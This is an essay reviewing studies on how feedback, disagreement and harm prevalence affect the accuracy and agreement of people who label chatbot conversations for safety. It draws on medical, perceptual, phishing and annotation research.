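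Feedback does not reliably improve performance. Kluger and DeNisi's *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996) combined 607 estimated effects based on 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, enough to move a person from the median to about the 66th percentile. But more than a third of the interventions lowered performance, and neither sampling error nor whether the feedback was positive or negative could explain this. The analysis covered many kinds of task, so that proportion may not hold for safety labelling. Since feedback can lower performance, a company should test a feedback programme on some of its annotators before giving it to all of them.

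### Two trials with doctors in training

Medicine is a closer comparison, because doctors also make difficult judgements and often never learn how they turned out. For *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (2023), Staal, Katarya and colleagues recruited 125 Dutch medical interns, 116 of whom completed the experiment. The interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from the same five options, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. CT scans had confirmed the correct diagnoses. The researchers randomly assigned the interns to get no feedback, to be told whether each diagnosis was right, or to be given the correct diagnosis and an explanation of how to recognise it. All the interns then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

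| Result on the ten new X-rays | No feedback | Right or wrong | Correct diagnosis explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses that were correct | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 5.74 | 6.38 | 6.39 |
| Variance in accuracy that confidence explained | 5% | 12% | 19% |

Both kinds of feedback clearly made the interns more accurate. The explanation added little, and the three-point difference between the two feedback groups was not statistically significant. This is some of the best evidence that hearing only "right" or "wrong" can improve skill.

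The evidence on calibration is weaker than the last row suggests. The researchers plotted average confidence against average accuracy, apparently with one point for each intern. A tighter pattern means that more confident interns tended to be more accurate. It does not show that interns knew which of their diagnoses were wrong. A group in which everyone overestimated their accuracy by 20 points could still score perfectly. If each point is one intern, a difference as large as that between 5% and 19% would arise by chance about one time in four in groups this size.

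If we treat the confidence ratings as percentages, as Staal and colleagues did, the interns without feedback were about 8 points overconfident. Those who heard "right" or "wrong" were about 1 point underconfident, and those who received explanations were about 4 points underconfident. Most of this change came from accuracy, which rose by 16 to 19 points while confidence rose by about 6. Staal and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the interns had become better at estimating their confidence or had simply become more accurate.

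Feedback did not improve calibration on difficult X-rays, where confidence explained only 1% or 2% of the variance in every group. But the test included only two difficult X-rays, so this result alone would be weak evidence.

A trial with harder cases provides stronger evidence. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021), 69 general-practice residents diagnosed 12 written cases and rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 9. After each case, half of the residents saw the correct diagnosis and compared it with their own. Accuracy was nearly identical, at 43% with feedback and 42% without, and feedback did not improve calibration.

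Feedback may even have made the residents' confidence less informative. Residents who received it gave an average confidence rating of 5.90 when right and 5.11 when wrong, a gap of 0.79. Without feedback, the averages were 6.49 and 5.30, a gap of 1.19. Confidence was lower with feedback mainly on correct diagnoses. The researchers suggested that residents became more cautious about everything after seeing their mistakes. They looked at correct and incorrect diagnoses separately only after finding no overall effect, so the result needs repeating.

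Difficulty is one likely reason the interns learned and the residents did not. An earlier study by Nederhand and colleagues found that the same kind of feedback improved calibration on easy cases. Kuhn and colleagues pointed out that doctors who are nearly always right can become well calibrated just by stating high confidence every time.

Repetition probably mattered too. The interns saw four examples of each diagnosis during training and two more in the test, so what they learned from one collapsed lung could help them recognise the next. The residents faced 12 different conditions, from scarlet fever to multiple sclerosis, so the right answer to one case helped little with the others. An annotator who sees a stream of similar phishing requests is more like the interns, while one who sees a suicide threat, then a bomb recipe, then a custody dispute is more like the residents.

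### When feedback moves the threshold and not the skill

The interns' improvement in skill is not typical of every task. In *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, Haddara and Rahnev (2022) showed people a grid of X's and O's for half a second and asked which letter was more common. About half the participants were told "correct" or "wrong" after each answer. In one experiment, 443 people each saw 330 grids. In another, 75 people each completed 500 trials a day for seven days.

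Feedback did not improve participants' ability to tell the grids apart (their sensitivity, d′) in either experiment. It did reduce their tendency to favour one letter, so they adjusted their threshold. Their confidence also became better calibrated, but the researchers measured this by whether people with higher sensitivity were more confident, which has the same weakness as the measure in the X-ray trial.

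This difference from the interns is unsurprising, because everybody in the letter experiment already knew what an X looked like and only found it hard to see enough of them in half a second. The interns still had to learn which shadows mattered. Safety annotators can read a conversation at their own pace, but they may not know which details distinguish a stalker from a worried relative. If so, feedback could improve their sensitivity, as long as the useful details recur often enough for them to notice.

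*Different types of feedback change decision criterion and sensitivity differently*, another perception study, found that feedback summarising a block of trials affected sensitivity but not the threshold, and that changes in threshold did not last overnight. If annotators flag more accurately on the afternoon of a feedback session, the company should therefore test them again a few days later.

### When annotators could learn from outcomes

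Weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players are unusually well calibrated, and Kelly and Mandel note that all of them receive timely feedback. This suggests that outcomes can teach people a lot under the right conditions, although forecasters and bettors with poor judgement may also quit sooner. Workplace Insight's *Accurate feedback doesn’t necessarily dent people’s overconfidence* describes a counterexample, a study of 3,388 competitive chess players in 22 countries, which found that overconfidence could persist even though the rating system continually tracked their results.

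Feedback is easiest to use when it comes quickly. The interns saw the result while the X-ray was still in front of them. An annotator who learns of an arrest eight months later will have read thousands of other conversations and may not remember why they passed this one. The company can help by saving the annotator's reasons and stated probability along with the label.

Annotators also need many outcomes. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had their participants answer 200 questions before the first feedback session, and Stone and Opel had theirs answer 100. An annotator who learns two outcomes a month would need more than four years to collect 100, and by then the policy and the ways people misuse chatbots would have changed. Pooling outcomes across annotators solves this problem for lessons about cues, but each annotator's calibration graph has to come from their own judgements.

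The outcomes annotators see must be representative of all their work. In the trials, participants in the feedback groups learned the outcome of every case, whatever answer they gave, but safety annotators hear mostly about items they flagged. Random audits by experts can provide feedback on the other items, but annotators would then be learning to predict the experts' judgements.

Explanations should matter most when annotators can't find the pattern themselves. They made little difference to the interns' accuracy, but the interns saw the same five diagnoses repeatedly. The experiments with cues suggest explanations would matter more in varied work, where an annotator might otherwise draw the wrong lesson from a single scam. But whoever writes the explanation knows how the case ended and will be tempted to present a weak clue as an obvious warning. They should check whether the clue also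 appears in conversations that proved harmless.

Judging whether code would work as an attack comes closest to meeting all these conditions, since tests are quick and can cover the code that annotators passed. Error messages may help explain a failure. A company could give these results to a randomly chosen half of its annotators, then compare both groups a week later on new code, without feedback. Judgements about what a user intends are much less promising, because few ever receive an outcome, and even a confirmed attack may not show which part of the conversation should have worried the annotator.

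## Whether feedback makes safety annotators agree

Feedback can bring annotators into agreement only if it deals with the reason they disagree. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that life feels pointless. The chatbot replies warmly and suggests calling a friend, but does not mention a crisis line. Five annotators judge whether the reply is safe. One passes it, and four flag it for different reasons:

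- One has labelled the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply.
- One thinks the policy's instruction to "offer support" requires a crisis line, although the policy doesn't mention crisis lines.
- One expects that users who don't see a number will be less likely to get help in time.
- One believes that a chatbot should never comfort people in distress without telling them it is not a professional, even if they would feel better not knowing.

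These reasons are a slip, a gap in the written policy, a prediction and a value. If the company later learns that the user called a friend and recovered, that is evidence only about the prediction, and it is weak evidence because it is a single outcome.

### Which disagreements an outcome can settle

A supervisor can correct a slip the same day by pointing to the instruction, without waiting for an outcome. Outcomes may even hide a slip such as confusing the message with the reply. Harmful messages and harmful replies often occur in the same conversation, so an annotator who labels the wrong one will often still give a label that matches the outcome.

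Outcomes can show that a gap in the policy matters. If several users who received warm replies without a crisis line later hurt themselves, whoever writes the policy has a reason to decide whether replies must include one. But annotators who interpret the same outcomes on their own may fill the gap differently. One may start to require a crisis line while another requires the chatbot to ask whether the user has a plan, and they will agree again only once someone writes a rule.

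Outcome feedback reduces disagreement most when annotators are making predictions. Suppose one annotator thinks 10% of requests for a stranger's home address lead to harassment and another thinks 40%, and each is as confident as if they had already seen ten cases. If both then learn the same ten outcomes, two of which involved harassment, their estimates will move to 15% and 30%. After 90 shared outcomes in total, 18 of which involved harassment, their estimates will be 19% and 22%.

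This works because the annotators see the same outcomes. Suppose instead that two annotators both start at 20%, and each hears only about their own next ten requests. If one hears of no harassment and the other hears of four cases, they will end up at 10% and 30%. This could easily happen by chance. If the true rate is 20%, an annotator would see ten harmless requests in a row about 11% of the time. A company that tells annotators only about their own cases may therefore make them disagree more.

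Even annotators who make the same prediction can choose different labels, because they may weigh errors differently. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, an annotator should flag an item when

probability of harm > 1 / (1 + k).

An annotator who considers missing a harmful request and flagging a harmless one equally bad should flag requests that have more than a 50% chance of leading to harassment. If the annotator considers a miss nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 10%. Suppose two annotators with these different thresholds learn that 20% of requests of a certain type lead to harassment. The one with the lower threshold will flag them and the other will pass them, though neither has made a factual mistake. If both had previously believed the figure was 5%, they would have passed every such request, so accurate feedback would create a disagreement. The company can end the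 disagreement by writing a threshold into the policy, but it then has to decide how bad each error is, which it can't determine from the outcomes.

### Sorting real disagreements

Labels alone do not show which of these causes applies. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to infer the cause from patterns in each person's labels. They used a dataset of 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The same 123 people judged every conversation. For each annotator, the researchers fitted a short set of rules that predicted the labels from features such as "model changes the subject", then compared these rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

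Some annotators misunderstood which part to label and flagged conversations in which the user was abusive but the chatbot's reply was harmless. Others flagged replies that changed the subject instead of refusing, or that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled both kinds of reply safe, but the policy did not clearly cover either, so Oesterling and colleagues classed these cases as ambiguities in the policy.

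Oesterling and colleagues also found differences between groups, which they attributed to values. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Annotators with a college degree labelled this unsafe, while those with a high school education or less labelled it safe. But the groups could also have disagreed about whether the user would put off seeing a doctor, which is a prediction. Oesterling and colleagues have no separate category for predictions, and fitted rules cannot identify them because they show only which features are associated with a flag, not what the annotator expected to happen.

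It would help to ask annotators separately for their own view and for their prediction of other people's. In *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 people rated AI-generated images from 0 to 4, once for how harmful they found the image themselves and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. The second rating is a prediction that can be roughly checked against other people's first ratings. Across five ethnic groups, average ratings ranged from 0.70 to 1.09 for harm to oneself and from 1.04 to 1.24 for harm to others. If "others" means people like their fellow annotators, the annotators overestimated how harmful others would find the images. But they may have been thinking of children or trauma survivors, so a company would need to specify whom it meant by "others" before giving feedback on the predictions.

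### How much annotators disagree

Berlin and Swanda gave the same detailed policy to three annotators and to three language models from different companies. The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 did not get a unanimous label for the user's intent.

| Category | Three annotators | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

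Annotators fail to be unanimous more often than any two of them disagree. When one of three annotators dissents on a yes-or-no label, two of the three possible pairs disagree. For non-violent crime, 301 conversations per 1,000 were not unanimous, so the average pair of annotators disagreed on two-thirds of those, or about 201 per 1,000. The average pair of models disagreed on about 56 per 1,000.

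The measure also does not correct for agreement by chance. Three people who flag almost nothing will nearly always be unanimous, even if they flag at random. This may explain the low figures for hate speech, because the conversations came from a benchmark that has no hate speech category.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two annotators, does allow for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

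A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If two annotators each flag half of all items, they will agree on 50% by chance, so a kappa of 0.55 would mean that they agreed on about 78%. That is the kappa that Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, found on prompts they had chosen because an automated classifier was unsure about them. The new labels matched those in the original dataset on only 72% of prompts. On difficult prompts like these, replacing the annotators could therefore change more than a quarter of the labels. (Kappa can be low even when people nearly always agree, if the harm is rare: *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports an average of 0.25 for scam labels on which raw agreement exceeded 97%.)

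Experts do not always agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. They then rated each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, the severity of potential harm, and how clearly the reply stated the chatbot's limits.

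The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies:

intraclass correlation = variation between replies / (variation between replies + variation between raters + error)

The psychiatrists' agreement score was 0.087 for the factor on the chatbot's limits. About 9% of the variation in their ratings came from the replies, and the other 91% came from the psychiatrists' different standards and from inconsistency. All eight factors scored below 0.40, which researchers usually call poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings would raise the score for the factor on the chatbot's limits only to 0.223.

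A second statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.203 for the same factor. Alpha compares how much people disagree about the same item with how much two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool differ. If one person rates every reply 4 and another rates every reply 2, they disagree on every reply. Two random ratings would often match because they came from the same person, so alpha is negative.

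Similarly, one psychiatrist here rated 332 of the 360 replies as 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague rated 4. Alpha was negative mostly because this psychiatrist had a much stricter standard, not because the two ranked the replies in opposite orders.

Interviews showed that the two psychiatrists disagreed because they used different criteria. The strict one gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the two hold incompatible values about what a chatbot should do.

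This is convincing, but some of the psychiatrists' reasons were predictions. The third psychiatrist worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat and never try again. A researcher could test that by randomly adding a disclaimer to some replies and comparing how many users come back, although effects on people's health might take years to appear. If the disclaimer drove people away, a psychiatrist who wanted it only for safety might stop asking for it, but one who thinks users have a right to know would still want it.

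### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Some disagreement arises because an annotator has no settled view, rather than from differences in values or predictions. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined cases in which the same person rated similar items more than once. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. Another, rating harm from 0 to 100, gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

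Annotators who contradicted themselves more often also rated prompts as less harmful (correlation −0.65). Inconsistency statistically accounts for about 42% of the variance in their average ratings. The more consistent half rated harm 13.19 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Making annotators more consistent would not necessarily make them stricter. Part of the link between consistency and strictness could come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. The data also don't show that the stricter ratings were correct, because nobody observed what happened after the prompts. But given the link, a company cannot assume that inconsistency will average out. If feedback mainly steadied the erratic annotators, it might also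 change how much the team flags overall.

Ghafouri and colleagues could not use people's demographics, politics or psychological traits to predict who would be inconsistent, so a company would have to measure inconsistency by showing annotators some items twice.

### What training did to agreement

The clearest report of agreement rising with feedback comes from outside safety, in *TOFUEVAL* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024). Professional linguists judged AI-written summaries of interviews and council meetings. They decided whether each sentence matched the original, whether the summary stayed on topic, and whether the topic was central to the discussion. After a practice session, pairs of linguists labelled the same material in several pilot rounds. After each round, the researchers compared the linguists' answers, gave each linguist individual feedback and revised the guidelines.

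Tang and colleagues write that kappa "increased from 0.1 to 0.3" after the additional training. If half the items fell in each of two categories, agreement would have risen from 55% to 65%. The wording could also mean that kappa rose by between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on the question, which fits the final values of 0.25 to 0.53 better. Under both readings, agreement improved but remained modest.

Feedback may not have caused all of the increase in agreement. The guidelines changed at the same time, and there was no control group. Agreement on relevance stayed low even after several rounds of feedback, so the researchers merged its five-point scale into two categories. Annotators may also agree more simply because they review their answers. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), annotators reviewed their answers to three tasks unrelated to safety, and agreement rose on all three. On one,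 alpha rose from 0.819 to 0.892.

Tang and colleagues made the most progress where annotators had written down their reasons. The researchers could tell from an explanation whether the annotator had reasoned badly or the guidelines were unclear, and could correct whichever was at fault. Asking for written reasons would add little work to safety labelling, at least for a sample of items.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, studied a task closer to safety labelling. Annotators compared the route a self-driving system planned with the route an expert driver took, and decided whether the plan added a threat. Two of the three researchers who acted as annotators at first gave noisy labels, much like those of people outside the project. The gap shrank considerably once the guidance included more worked examples. The three reached a Fleiss'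 kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.71 across 151 scenes.

The study reports no kappa from before the new examples, and the two outsiders did not receive the same training. The examples also taught annotators to flag any plausible added danger, including future danger. Higher agreement therefore shows that the researchers learned to apply this standard, not that they became better at predicting crashes.

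Neither study used real outcomes. The linguists received feedback on how their answers compared with their colleagues' answers and with the guidelines. The planned routes were only lines drawn over recorded scenes, so nobody could observe whether they would have caused a collision.

No known trial compares agreement among safety annotators with and without outcome feedback. Among the nearest studies, *PAM* (2025) describes nine annotators who applied written moderation policies after a practice round of 20 examples. They received feedback by message as they worked, but all nine received it as part of their job, not as an experiment. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) followed seven in-house annotators who received feedback directly and 40 contractors who received it through an intermediary. Both groups created conversations rather than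 judging safety, and they also differed in age and experience.

Practice can also change annotators without feedback. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people who labelled attempts at social influence became faster and more confident over time. A company that runs a feedback programme without a control group could easily mistake this growing confidence for a benefit of the programme.

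### The case for rewriting the rule

Berlin and Swanda argue for changing the policy rather than the annotators. They write a long document for each category of harm, with required elements, decision steps, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. The one for harassment is over 300 lines. Models from different companies then use the document to label real conversations. When the models disagree, software traces the disagreement to a passage in the document and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. The models then relabel the same conversations to check whether the correction worked.

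Having a model apply the written policy has advantages over training annotators. Most people cannot keep hundreds of lines of rules in mind for every category, so annotators fall back on intuition. Policies also change often, and each change would require retraining every annotator, whereas a model reads the current policy for each conversation. When a model gives a strange label, the policy's author can check the rule it cited.

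The results support this. Two of the models disagreed about the user's intent on 22.9 conversations per 1,000 when given a one-paragraph definition of harassment, and on 0.4 when given the full document. Some of this drop may come from the models flagging fewer conversations, because the full document excludes many cases that the short definition covers, such as fiction with no real target. If two models each flag one conversation in 1,000, they can disagree on at most two per 1,000.

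The comparison with people is also less one-sided than it looks, because the models answered a separate yes-or-no question for each category and the annotators did not. Berlin and Swanda examined the 91 cases in which most annotators and most models chose different labels. Annotators had often filed a conversation under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, instead of judging whether it was also a non-violent crime. A company could ask annotators the same separate questions, which might remove many of these errors without any training.

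Even so, for a company that wants thousands of labels to follow a written policy, the approach looks better than anything feedback has achieved so far. It directly addresses both annotators' mistakes and gaps in the policy, without waiting months for an outcome such as an arrest.

Its weakness is that a precise rule can be consistently wrong about harm. Suppose a company's policy excludes death threats with no identifiable target, as Berlin and Swanda's does, and some people who make such threats go on to attack strangers. Three models that follow the policy will all pass these conversations, and because they agree, the procedure for finding gaps will not reveal the problem. Berlin and Swanda checked the labels against experts' decisions and other models' labels, but not against what users later did.

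Outcomes can reveal this kind of failure. The company can collect confirmed cases that every model passed and identify which rule let them through. If it finds a pattern, it can draft a new rule and also test it on harmless conversations to see how many false alarms it would cause. A correction to the document then applies to every later label. This feedback goes to the policy's author and works whether people or models do the labelling.

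Outcomes could also help with the disagreements that remain after the document is finished. In a sample that Berlin and Swanda checked, most were cases where two rules applied and the right choice depended on how suspicious to be of the user. Many involved role-play about real people. The rules alone can't settle these cases, because the answer depends partly on how often users who make such requests go on to harass the person. The company could estimate this from audits and confirmed cases and add the figure to the document.

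### Disagreement worth keeping

Disagreement between annotators can also contain information that a company would lose by removing it. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups flagged some conversations that the overall majority considered safe. A company that keeps only the majority's label will train its model without any record of those objections.

Annotators in the minority sometimes know something the others don't. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, describe an earlier study in which community members recognised signs of gang activity in images where specially trained social work students had missed them. They argue that experts know a company's policy better, while ordinary annotators may know more about how harm occurs in their own lives. They also argue that pushing people towards consensus on a divisive topic does not make the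 labels more correct.

Disagreement can also expose harms that a policy leaves out. The annotators in *Just a Strange Pic* judged images for bias, sexual content and violence, and wrote 5,372 comments. Many described fear or disgust at distorted faces and bodies, which none of the three categories covered. Annotators agreed less on images that drew comments about protecting others from harm or moral purity. If the company had simply told these annotators that their labels were wrong, they might have stopped mentioning what bothered them.

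But some dissenting labels are mistakes and don't deserve protection, like those of the person who scored the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100. Showing an item again is a useful first test, because an annotator with a real conviction should usually give it the same label. However, an annotator who always labels the user's message instead of the reply will also be consistent, so the company should ask for the reason before deciding whether to correct the label or keep it.

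Whether feedback erases useful disagreement depends on what annotators learn to match. If a company reports only what the majority or an expert chose, as it does with known-answer items, annotators can improve their scores by guessing that choice. Annotators who had objected when a chatbot changed the subject would learn to pass such replies, and the company would no longer see that its policy was unclear.

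Feedback about real outcomes poses less risk to annotators' values, but it can still skew them. A threat that ends in an arrest produces a record, while a humiliating reply that makes someone feel worthless usually does not. Annotators who hear only about arrests may come to take humiliation less seriously, even though everything they learned was true.

A company can reduce this risk by asking annotators separately how likely each item is to lead to a specified harm and whether the policy should allow it. Annotators would get outcome feedback only on the first answer. The second answer, with the annotator's reason, would go to the people who write the policy. The company should also keep the original answers to both questions, so that if annotators later agree more, it can check whether their predictions improved or they just stopped objecting to the policy.

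## Routine feedback when harm is rare

If a company could tell annotators the outcome of every label, including labels on conversations they passed, they would nearly always hear that the conversation was harmless. Violations are often rare in the material that safety teams review, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) point out from their work at the image-sharing site Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Complete feedback would correct the false impression that annotators get from hearing mostly about their flags. But it could make them miss more harm, because people who keep hearing that items were harmless tend to want more evidence before they flag one.

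### What an annotator hears in a quiet queue

Suppose an annotator with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 trained on conversations of which half were harmful, and flags 84% of harmful conversations and 16% of harmless ones. The two kinds of error were equally common in training. The annotator then keeps the same threshold on a live queue where 2% of conversations are harmful. Out of 1,000 conversations, the annotator catches 17 of the 20 harmful ones but also flags about 155 harmless ones. With full feedback, the annotator will learn of about 155 false alarms and three misses, and will find that nine out of ten flags were wrong.

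Most annotators would respond to routine feedback by flagging less, and the feedback would reinforce this because false alarms would drop quickly, while the extra misses would be too few to be noticed much.

Schwark, Sandry and colleagues (2012), in *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search*, suggest that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. When half the items are targets, this leads to a neutral threshold. In the live queue, our annotator could equalize the two errors only by letting the hit rate fall to 40%, with 12 misses and 12 false alarms per 1,000 conversations.

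People may also stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, asked 141 students to look for a letter T among similar shapes. The students' average score (hit rate minus false-alarm rate) was 0.56 when half the displays contained a T and 0.40 when a tenth did. Students who searched longer before answering "absent" did much better on the rare targets, with a correlation of 0.79. An annotator who expects to find no harm might skim the second half of a long conversation, and changing their threshold for flagging harm will not help if they never read the harmful request.

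### The low-prevalence effect

When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them, a pattern psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The largest review, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a letter, a tumour or a weapon in a suitcase. Each comparison had one condition in which targets appeared in 1% to 30% of displays (usually 2% to 5%) and another in which they appeared in about half.

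For each condition, they calculated the threshold as

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2.

A neutral threshold is 0 and a stricter one is positive. The table gives the results in standard deviations. A negative figure for the threshold means people were stricter when targets were rare.

| Result | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in threshold | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 |
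| Shift in sensitivity | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 |
| Extra shift in threshold with feedback after every item | −0.97 | −1.86 to −0.08 |
| Extra shift in threshold with summaries after a block of items | 0.14 | −0.27 to 0.55 |

The shift in threshold is very large, and there was no reliable change in sensitivity.

The result for feedback is less certain. Its confidence interval runs from almost no extra shift to nearly two standard deviations. It also comes from comparing different studies, and those that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Caruso and colleagues ran 24 analyses of this kind and found two significant results, when chance alone would produce about one. But they had predicted the effect of feedback in advance.

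The other significant result was that thresholds shifted further when the prevalence gap was wider. This matters for safety work because annotators may train on a balanced set and then move to a stream with very little harm.

Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts (p = 0.013), which can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are a more likely cause. They note that the range in which they expect future results to fall, −3.50 to −0.10, is entirely negative. Part of the pattern may also come from how the measure is calculated, because its standard error grows with the size of the effect. But Caruso and colleagues included only published studies, and could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. The direction of the effect seems reliable, but −1.80 may well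 overstate its size.

### The opposite drift

Without feedback, people may instead widen a category as its members become rare. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) showed this in seven studies. In the simplest, participants judged whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. When the share of blue dots fell from half to 6%, they began to call some purplish dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. This happened even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency.

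The last study is much closer to safety labelling. In it, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals averaging about 25 words. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give people a plant, tell them that it relieved itching, and record their reaction when it caused itching instead. For half the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from 33% to about 4%. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, while those for whom the share stayed at 33% did not.

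Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) then showed that feedback could reverse the drift (*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*). They analysed data from 51 people who judged the same kind of dots, once with feedback after every answer and once without. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after 200 trials. After the drop, participants called fewer dots blue when they had feedback and more when they did not. Sensitivity changed little. A second experiment with 48 people and invented shapes gave similar results, except that participants who had the feedback condition first stayed strict after the feedback stopped.

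Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that people monitor whatever information they have. Without feedback, they know only how often they answer "blue". When they give that answer less often, they may suspect that they have become too strict and loosen their threshold. With feedback, they can also see their errors, which are mostly false alarms once targets are rare, so they tighten the threshold.

Caruso and colleagues attribute the shift more to the confirmations. They think each message that an item was correctly passed strengthens the expectation that the next one will be harmless too. If confirmations cause the shift, a company could leave them out and report only errors. If news of false alarms causes it, that would not help, and the selective feedback annotators already receive would be especially harmful because it reports false alarms and almost no misses. Participants in the experiments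 received both kinds of message together, so the results cannot show which kind causes the shift.

Both drifts could mislead a company about its progress. Suppose it trains its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests more often, and harmful replies become rarer. Annotators without feedback might begin to flag milder replies, and the company would conclude that the chatbot had barely improved. If annotators received feedback after every label, they might raise their threshold for flagging, and the improvement would look larger than it was.

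### Which drift to expect from people who read conversations

Feedback makes people stricter in a wide range of tasks. Without it, they sometimes become looser, but this effect is less consistent. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 people with professional experience of blood samples to identify abnormal white blood cells. When the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became stricter with feedback, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group's threshold changed reliably. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found similar results in a large online study of skin lesions.

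When people compare a face with an identity document and mismatches are rare, feedback also shifts their threshold. *When experience does not promote expertise* tested security professionals, and it does not support using feedback to reduce missed fakes. Earlier face-matching studies without feedback gave mixed results.

| Material | Study | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and invented shapes | Lyu and colleagues | Stricter | Looser in most conditions |
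| Research proposals | Levari and colleagues | Not tested | Looser |
| Blood cells | Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe | Stricter | No reliable change |
| Skin lesions | Wolfe | Stricter | No reliable change |

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest that drift toward a looser standard depends on how clear the standard is. People can easily tell whether a letter is a T, but they can reasonably disagree about where blue begins or what makes a proposal unethical. Safety labels can be clear or ambiguous. A policy that defines the category only as "harmful content" leaves annotators free to widen it, while one with required elements and worked examples should give them less room to drift.

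Reading also differs from visual search because the annotator has to interpret what a user means rather than find a small object. The ethics-board study is therefore the best guide to what happens without feedback. For reading with feedback, the closest evidence comes from phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money. In *Does Penalty Help People Learn to Detect Phishing Emails?*, Singh, Aggarwal and Gonzalez (2024) trained about 590 people on 40 emails each, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were phishing. The 25% group became slightly less ready to call an email phishing, while the other two groups became readier to do so. The share of phishing emails had no significant effect on how much people's sensitivity changed.

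People who had seen few phishing emails in training also became less overconfident, while those who had seen many became more overconfident. But even the lowest share of phishing emails in training, 25%, is far higher than the share of harmful items an annotator is likely to see in routine work.

The evidence from emails at more realistic prevalence levels is mixed. Wei's (2023) master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate earlier reports that people miss more phishing emails when they are rare. Participants sorted real emails of which 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% were phishing, and the groups did not differ significantly in sensitivity, threshold or misses. This suggests caution in applying results from search tasks to text, although miss rates are hard to measure at 1% prevalence, when 100 emails contain only one phishing attempt.

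I expect feedback after every label to make safety annotators stricter, but I am less confident about the size of the effect than the search studies alone would justify. An annotator who gets no feedback could become stricter or more lenient. Many annotators will know that harm is rare in their queue, and Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe describe an earlier experiment in which telling people the prevalence was enough to make them stricter.

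### When the most accurate threshold is the wrong one

A stricter threshold is not necessarily a mistake. If the only aim is to get as many labels right as possible, annotators should demand more evidence when harm is rare. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the best threshold is

c = ln[(1 − p) / (p × k)] / d′,

where p is the prevalence and k is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The hit rate is then the percentage that corresponds to a z value of d′/2 − c, and the false-alarm rate the one that corresponds to −d′/2 − c.

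For our annotator, d′ is 2. If half the conversations are harmful and both errors are equally bad, c is 0, which gives 84% hits and 16% false alarms. If 2% are harmful, the odds against harm are 49 to 1, and c rises to ln(49)/2, or about 1.95. To be as accurate as possible, the annotator should then flag only about 17% of harmful conversations and 0.2% of harmless ones.

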